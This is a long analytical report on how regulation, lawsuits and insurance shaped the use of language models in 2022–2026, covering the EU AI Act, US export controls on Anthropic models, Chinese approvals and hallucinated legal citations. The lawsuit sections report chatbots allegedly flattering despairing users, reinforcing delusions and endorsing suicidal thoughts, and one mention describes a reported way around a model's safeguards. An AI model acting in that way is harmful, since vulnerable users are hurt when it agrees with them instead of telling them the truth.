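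The duties for high-risk systems are the most demanding. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep logs, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and secure. Providers may assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, but many regulated products need an outside assessor.

When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000–7,500, for a total of 5–9% of the system's value. Users would also spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight. These costs would be substantial for a small firm with a single tool but not for a bank.

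The estimates were too low, at least for companies that had to prepare without instructions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" and attributes it to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without standards, each company must work out for itself what "accurate" or "secure" requires. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023, but they missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline that August. According to the European Parliament, they had published one standard by October 2026.

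The Omnibus therefore postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for regulated products. The European Union reasoned that the lack of standards would have raised costs too much to justify the original date. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of those duties would have begun. It also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now need only take measures to support that understanding.

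Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they postponed the law's excessive demands without removing them. This is a serious criticism of the law Europe will have in 2028. Because of the delay, no company had been required to meet the high-risk duties by December 2026, so any effect those duties had on the use of language models came from companies preparing for them or avoiding them.

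The Omnibus made the law stricter in one respect by adding a ban on sexual images. The ban covers general-purpose tools if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must match current technical practice and demonstrably make such images less likely, but they don't have to be perfect. A developer can therefore keep its product on the market by making its safeguards more reliable.

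### From reporting to voluntary testing in the United States

President Biden's October 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests, but it didn't let officials block releases. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term in January 2025, and three days later signed an order that effectively ended the testing requirements, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

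The administration changed course because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had limited a preview to about 50 companies. Platformer reported that the White House objected on security grounds when Anthropic planned to expand access to 120.

In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on voluntary testing, then cancelled the signing a few hours before. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that the draft deferred to the industry so much that it disclaimed any mandatory authority, yet a few last-minute calls still stopped it. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days, according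 to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had wanted 14.

Under the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered". Developers may then choose to give the government early access. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

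### The models held back in June 2026

Section 3(c) limited what officials could do under that order but left their powers under other laws unchanged. Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used one of those powers to direct Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The models were Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic had just launched for general use. To ensure that it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

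The government never published the order. It most likely rested on a 2018 export control act, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never applied one to every foreigner in the world.

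Anthropic and the government disagreed about the reason for the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said this amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the episode had damaged trust. Outsiders haven't seen the order or the government's evidence, so they can't tell whether the risk justified the recall.

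The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days. A few approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a week earlier. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models. AEI, a Washington think tank, argued in an analysis of these terms that American companies were now only "nominally free to release their models".

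OpenAI was treated more mildly during the same weeks. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first request that an American company restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company also objected to making such requests the norm, because they kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems. The administration then cleared the model, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave 9 July as the public launch date, 13 days after the preview began.

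These cases support Yudkowsky's claim that governments would block valuable uses. Customers wanted the models and were already using Fable 5, and the government objected to what the models could do for an attacker, not to mistakes in ordinary work. But the delays lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. The greater harm may have been to businesses that built products on Fable 5 and lost access to it within hours. A company that fears another recall may connect its software to two suppliers instead of one, and so spend more on integration even if no recall comes.

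### The White House Accord

By early August the administration had finished the voluntary testing framework and was reviewing it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a broader set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The promises cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

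The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when officials met the six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Accord does not cover the hospitals, banks and shops that use the models.

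### State laws and the attempt to override them

Congress passed no general AI statute, so the binding American rules came from the states. California's came closest to a national standard, since most of the large developers are based there. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have forbidden the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers don't need the state's approval to release a model, but they must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

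Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act allows 72 hours for reporting incidents and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It was due to apply from 1 January 2027, so it did not bind anyone between 2022 and 2026.

Both states also regulated AI companions, one of the products Yudkowsky had expected officials to leave alone. California requires companies to disclose that their companion chatbots are machines and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and it lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has required similar safeguards since November 2025. These laws add to a company's costs but don't prevent it from selling AI companions.

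Colorado's law of May 2024 covered more of the economy. It applied to companies that use AI in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care, and required them to assess the risk of discrimination. It most resembled the European high-risk tier and was also postponed. In August 2025 the legislature moved its start from February to June 2026 to allow time to reconsider its contents.

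The industry's main complaint was that fifty states could write fifty different laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. That December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funds. The law firm Lathrop GPM read the June 2026 order as building on the December one. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, though Congress can override them. The White House (2026) proposed a national framework for AI, but Congress had not enacted it as of July. The dispute left companies unsure which state laws would survive, while they still had to obey the ones in force.

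### Permission before release in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that can influence opinion, it must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process. Violations can bring warnings, orders to suspend the service and fines under older laws on data and cybersecurity.

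As part of the assessment, a company prepares at least 2,000 test questions under technical guidance from February 2024. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. Whether an answer is acceptable depends largely on its political content. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything.

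The draft of April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. Regulators dropped this requirement before the measures took effect and instead asked companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability. The final text also exempts research and internal tools that aren't offered to the public, so a factory could give its engineers a model without going through the filing process.

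The clearest delay was at Baidu, the search company, which presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Invited testers and business customers had access in between. It is uncertain how much of the five and a half months was due to the regulator, because Baidu was also still improving the product, which had disappointed many people at its launch. Approvals then came quickly. The regulator reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year. By June 2025 China had 515 million users of generative AI, according to the China Internet Network Information Center. Mass use is therefore possible under a permission rule, at least where the government wants the technology to spread.

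### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

In a white paper of March 2023, the British government decided against a general AI law. It set out five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, such as personal data for the privacy regulator and banking for the financial regulator. The principles carried no penalties of their own. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests powerful models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. Anthropic said the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

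In July 2024 Britain's new government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Developers therefore needed no permission to release a chatbot there and faced no AI-specific fines.

Regulators took four rather different approaches to language models. Yudkowsky had told Christiano that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes, whereas Christiano had expected some jurisdictions to stay open while others closed. Christiano's expectation was closer to what happened, although the American controls of June 2026 showed that one government could cut off customers in every country at once.

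### Older laws and planned laws

Laws that existed before the AI Act also applied to language models, so "light" is an incomplete description of their regulation. The AI Act keeps EU data protection law in force under Article 2(7), in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and Italy's privacy regulator used it against ChatGPT in 2023. It also requires personal data to be accurate, which is difficult for a system that hallucinates. In April 2024 the campaign group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it couldn't correct the error. A more reliable model would remove much of that legal problem.

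American consumer law had a smaller effect. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission barred the AI writing company Rytr from selling a service that used a language model to generate customer reviews, because the reviews could contain invented details. In December 2025 the commission set the order aside, citing the administration's AI policy.

Older laws, including copyright, product liability and the rules for doctors, lawyers and banks, were a real expense but seldom made a developer wait for permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of books, far more than a violation of the new state AI laws would cost. California's maximum penalty, for example, is $1 million per violation. The settlement didn't require Anthropic to withdraw its models.

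Planned laws can also have an effect before they apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, but the postponement became law only in July 2026. During those eight months, a company building a hiring tool could prepare for the August deadline without standards or bet on a delay. Some companies may sensibly have done neither and waited, like the managers in the earlier example who wait to see whether a regulator will ban their project.

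But the Act also gives companies a reason to hurry. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can generally keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This exemption is less useful to makers of language-model products, who often replace the underlying model within months, than to makers of machines that stay the same for years. The high-risk duties also apply only to the listed uses, so fear of them could explain why a European bank hesitated over automated credit decisions, but not why it was slow to use a language model for marketing copy or internal reports.

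## Courts, liability and insurance

A company that needs no permission to offer a chatbot may still have to pay for harm the chatbot causes. By December 2026, courts had punished hundreds of lawyers for filing material that a model had made up, but most payments for model errors were small. The most serious claims, over deaths, had been settled privately or were still open.

### Who pays when a model is wrong

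The defendant may be the company that built the model, the company that offered it to customers, or the professional who relied on it.

| Defendant | Legal ground | What the claimant or court must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Product liability | A defective design or inadequate warning caused the harm |
| Developer | Defamation | The model made a false and damaging statement about someone to another person, and the developer was at fault |
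| Developer or deploying company | Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm |
| Deploying company | Negligent misrepresentation | A customer reasonably relied on a careless false statement and lost money |
| Professional user | Court sanctions, discipline or malpractice | The professional broke a duty to the court or the client |

Contracts then shift some of the cost from developers to their customers. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, limit what it owes a user to $100 or the user's payments over the previous year, whichever is greater. A business that builds on a developer's model usually accepts a limit on the developer's liability too, so it can owe its own customers far more than it can recover from the developer. In California, a law in force since January 2026 stops defendants, including these businesses, from arguing that an AI caused the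 harm autonomously.

Air Canada made a version of that argument in the best-known case about a company that deployed a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused to refund part of the fare.

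In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

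If a chatbot saves an airline C$5 per conversation, the savings from 163 conversations cover an award of that size. The tribunal did not order Air Canada to remove the chatbot. The airline had told Moffatt a year earlier that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, and reporters could not find the chatbot on the site after the ruling. Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the system was probably an older kind of chatbot. The tribunal's reasoning still applies to language models, though a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

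### Sanctions for invented citations

Lawyers have by far the longest record of liability for hallucinations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them $5,000, partly because, after filing the brief, they avoided finding out the truth and made misleading statements to the court.

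Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of cases in which a court has found or implied that someone relied on material hallucinated by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave a total of 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves and so have no law licence at risk.

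Penalties are usually light. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries in October and found 587 that involved a lawyer. Only 158 of those recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Some of these sums are the other side's legal fees rather than fines. Professional sanctions appear in 116 entries, some of which also record a payment.

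Professional sanctions can cost much more than the fines. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer served a 90-day suspension after failing to tell the court about fake cases and falsely blaming an intern. A lawyer who earns $200,000 a year would lose about $49,000 in 90 days without work, or sixteen times the median payment. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000. In November 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reported a ban on a lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and wrong citations.

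Invented citations also affect people who didn't use them. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that didn't exist. The following month Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order and sent the case back after both a prosecutor and a judge had used invented citations.

Lawyers kept using AI despite this. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year before. The courts punished people for failing to check its output but took no action against the tools. Vaquill's analysis shows that lawyers also got false citations from products sold for legal research, so choosing a specialist tool was no defence.

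The number of cases fell during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 from October to late November. He thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, and attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If he is right, these improvements did more than deterrence to reduce the problem.

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds many decisions late. Subtracting the 2026 figures from his total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. He therefore seems to have added more than 200 of the older cases after that, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because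 nobody knows how many filings used AI without anyone noticing a mistake.

### False statements about people

Defamation looked like a serious threat to developers in 2023, because a model can generate false criminal accusations against real people. That year a journalist received output from ChatGPT with a fabricated claim that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim, did not believe it and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

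In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She reasoned that a reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings, and who knew what this journalist knew, would not have taken the statement as fact. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and Walters had suffered no loss. A developer can therefore partly protect itself by telling users that its product is unreliable. Air Canada had no such protection, because it presented the chatbot's answer as its own customer information. The two rulings come from different countries and areas of law, but together they suggest that users are responsible for checking the output of a general tool that a developer offers with warnings, while a business is responsible for checking what its own chatbot tells customers.

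The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on bias in its AI, without disclosing any payment. He then sued Google for $15 million. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, also sued Google, because its AI search summaries wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River said customers had cancelled contracts, evidence of loss that Walters lacked. Neither suit against Google had reached a judgment by the end of 2025.

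Complaints of this kind did lead companies to restrict some products. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to produce certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison. A year later Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. Developers could still use Gemma through other channels. Both restrictions were responses to false statements, and neither made a widely used product unavailable to its customers.

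### Suits over deaths and injuries

Lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides have put more pressure on developers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the AI companion company Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design. The judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

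The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies were also settling cases from Colorado, New York and Texas. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* reported that the companies did not disclose the terms.

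By then Character.AI had made the largest product change in any of these disputes. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, which had been the point of the service. No court had ordered the change, and the company cited news reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuits were one pressure among several.

OpenAI faces many more claims. In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, which critics found too agreeable. More suits followed that October, including one over the death of Mathias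 Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. At the start of December, the families still did not know whether they could hold the company legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

Some newer suits concern plain mistakes. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule to reduce her anti-seizure medication. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their argument that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. In another suit, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

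State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general filed coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company advertised its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also complain that it collected children's data and gave the false impression that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". These suits could cost far more than private claims. Arizona's consumer fraud law, for instance, allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so a court that counted 100,000 such violations could in principle impose $1 billion.

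OpenAI has kept ChatGPT on sale while the cases proceed, but has changed it. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide. It also retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the reason it gave was that very few people still chose the model.

These cases don't fit neatly under either regulation or unreliability. A hallucinated dosage is an error, but a chatbot that agrees with a despairing user may be consistently doing what its training rewarded, so making it more consistent would not help. The suits also mainly targeted companion and general chat products, where Yudkowsky had expected AI to make money because officials had little control. Private plaintiffs sued over these products before most legislators acted on them.

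### The sums compared with revenue

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, the largest by an AI developer, was over pirated books rather than errors made by its models. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books and to destroy the pirated files.

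In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, Georgia Tech professor Deven Desai said that books cost about $20 each and that Anthropic "should've just bought them". At that price, half a million books would have cost $10 million. Anthropic is paying the $1.5 billion settlement in instalments. It paid $450 million on 19 August 2026 and owes another payment by 25 September 2027, according to AllMind's investor guide, *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

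| Matter | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | C$812 | Air Canada's revenue in 2024: about C$22 billion |
| Median payment by an American lawyer | $3,000 | Ten hours of work at $300 an hour |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Nothing | OpenAI's revenue in 2025: about $13 billion |
| Character.AI settlements | Undisclosed | Character.AI's annual revenue: tens of millions of dollars |
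| Authors' settlement with Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Anthropic's annual rate of revenue in August 2025: just over $5 billion |

The copyright settlement equalled almost a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, and the company kept growing. If a settlement that large didn't stop a developer, the known awards for errors could hardly have done so. This comparison leaves out the undisclosed settlements, which matter particularly for Character.AI because a payment that its co-defendant Google could easily afford could have ruined the smaller company.

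### Insurance

Insurance turns an unpredictable loss into a regular cost, so a firm that can't buy it may avoid a use that would be profitable on average. In the first years after ChatGPT's release, many ordinary business policies didn't mention AI, which left insurers exposed to claims they had not priced. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

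Insurers worry most about errors that affect many policyholders at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and rarely more than $130 million. If all 10,000 use the same model and there is a 1% chance that it fails for all of them, the average is still $100 million, but in a bad year the insurer pays $10 billion. It can't spread that risk by selling more policies to users of the same model.

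Some insurers now cover AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer cover for losses from AI errors through the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla's insurers first assess how well a system works, and the policy pays if performance drops well below that level. A chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time when tested and later managed only 85% might qualify. The company still bears any losses from mistakes within the expected 5%. Even where an insurer covers routine errors, the premium must at least match the average loss, so the firm still pays for its model's errors.

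There is little evidence that either kind of policy changed what firms deployed. The standard exclusions came too late to explain slow adoption between 2022 and 2025, and insurers can choose whether to add them. A company that loses cover can still use a model and bear the risk itself, though this is easier for a bank than for a small accounting firm. The developers are in a similar position. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because insurers were unwilling to cover the sums they might owe, but both companies kept releasing models.

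### The two European directives

The European Union planned two laws to make compensation easier but kept only one, the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

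The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt. Only individuals can claim, not businesses. Its effect on chatbots is uncertain because its preamble states that information is not a product. Developers may argue that a false answer is merely information, while claimants will reply that the defect is in the software that generated it.

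The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped people suing for negligence. Courts could have presumed that a company's breach of certain duties caused the AI's harmful output, and claimants could have demanded evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. By early December 2026, neither this proposal nor the Product Liability Directive had led to a judgment about a language model. Companies may have prepared for the Product Liability Directive, but it cannot explain any hesitation to use language models for drafting letters or analysing sales figures, where errors seldom injure anyone.

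### A weak brake or a quiet one

The argument that legal risk has limited use only slightly rests on what people did after the risks became public. Lawyers used AI more while sanctions multiplied, and OpenAI's revenue grew while families sued it. Companies responded by blocking a name, adding parental controls or excluding minors. Character.AI's restriction on teenagers is the best example of a popular use that ended under legal pressure, though the plaintiffs alleged that the product itself was dangerous.

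The opposing case is that court judgments are a poor measure of how much liability deters firms. A firm that fears a lawsuit keeps an employee between the model and the customer, and any harm the employee prevents never reaches a court. Awards are therefore likely to be small whether liability has little effect or a large one. Erdil and Besiroglu had this kind of caution in mind when they counted firms' reluctance to let AI work unsupervised as a form of regulation. Settlements with secret terms hide more of the effect, since other companies' lawyers may know roughly how much was paid even if the public doesn't.

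This second argument is most convincing for licensed professionals. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for every citation in it, whichever tool supplied them, and a suspension threatens the lawyer's own income rather than an employer's. Even for lawyers, though, the burden of liability depends partly on how reliable the tool is. Under the American Bar Association's guidance, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task, so a better tool may need less checking. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring every lawyer to certify how they had used AI, but decided against it.

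It is less plausible that fear of liability has quietly limited the use of language models in most office work. A company that sends a customer a wrong price or builds a product on a false analysis loses money and goodwill even without a lawsuit, so it would want someone to check the output even if nobody could sue. Showing that liability limited use would require comparing firms that faced the same errors but different legal exposure, and the court records contain no such comparison.

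## Bans, delayed launches and self-driving cars

Comparing countries that apply different rules to the same model tests the effect of regulation more directly than court records do. If a rule takes effect in one country but not in its neighbours, any gap in use that then opens between them is probably due to the rule. The comparison measures the effect of only one rule, usually for a few months. It leaves out products that nobody attempted anywhere, and it shows no gap if every country discourages a use equally, as Yudkowsky expected.

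### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against OpenAI, and the company cut off Italian users the next day. The Garante gave four grounds in its announcement (Otto Schmidt, *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, 2023): OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, it had no apparent legal basis for using the data to train its models, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and nothing stopped young children from using it.

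The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice about its training data, let people object to the use of their data, and ask users their age. It also had to let people request correction of false statements about themselves, or deletion of the data if correction was technically impossible. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) reported that Italians regained access on 28 April, after 28 days.

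OpenAI could therefore satisfy the order without making ChatGPT more accurate, and even perfect accuracy would not have resolved the other three objections. The suspension is unusually clear evidence for Yudkowsky's side, because a rule stopped a product that people were using and unreliability was only a small part of the reason. In February, the Garante had also barred the companion app Replika from processing Italians' data, contrary to his forecast for AI companions.

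The legal consequences for OpenAI were small. The Garante fined it €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land. The same court had suspended the fine a year earlier, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

### What the suspension did to programmers and share prices

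The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the suspension affected programmers. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It found that Italian users' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. People still cite that figure, but the economists have since replaced that version.

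The new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It measures how activity changed from the four working days before the suspension to the four after it, and subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. On an average day, about 23% of users produced something. The estimated effect of the suspension was to raise that share by 0.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so a large drop in the number of active programmers is very unlikely.

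The effects differed with experience. Users with newer accounts, whom the study treats as less experienced, became slightly more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, though this result is only weakly significant, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users closed slightly fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't easily correct, but add that it may simply have distracted them. If the faulty code explanation is right, the suspension protected beginners from the model's errors for a few days.

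Many Italians also found ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher than expected over the week. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one website for four working days, when programmers had good substitutes.

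Judging by share prices, however, the suspension seems to have hurt some Italian companies. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, sorted listed Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could help with and matched them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the suspension, the more exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value relative to the less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies lost more. The Italian market as a whole didn't change significantly.

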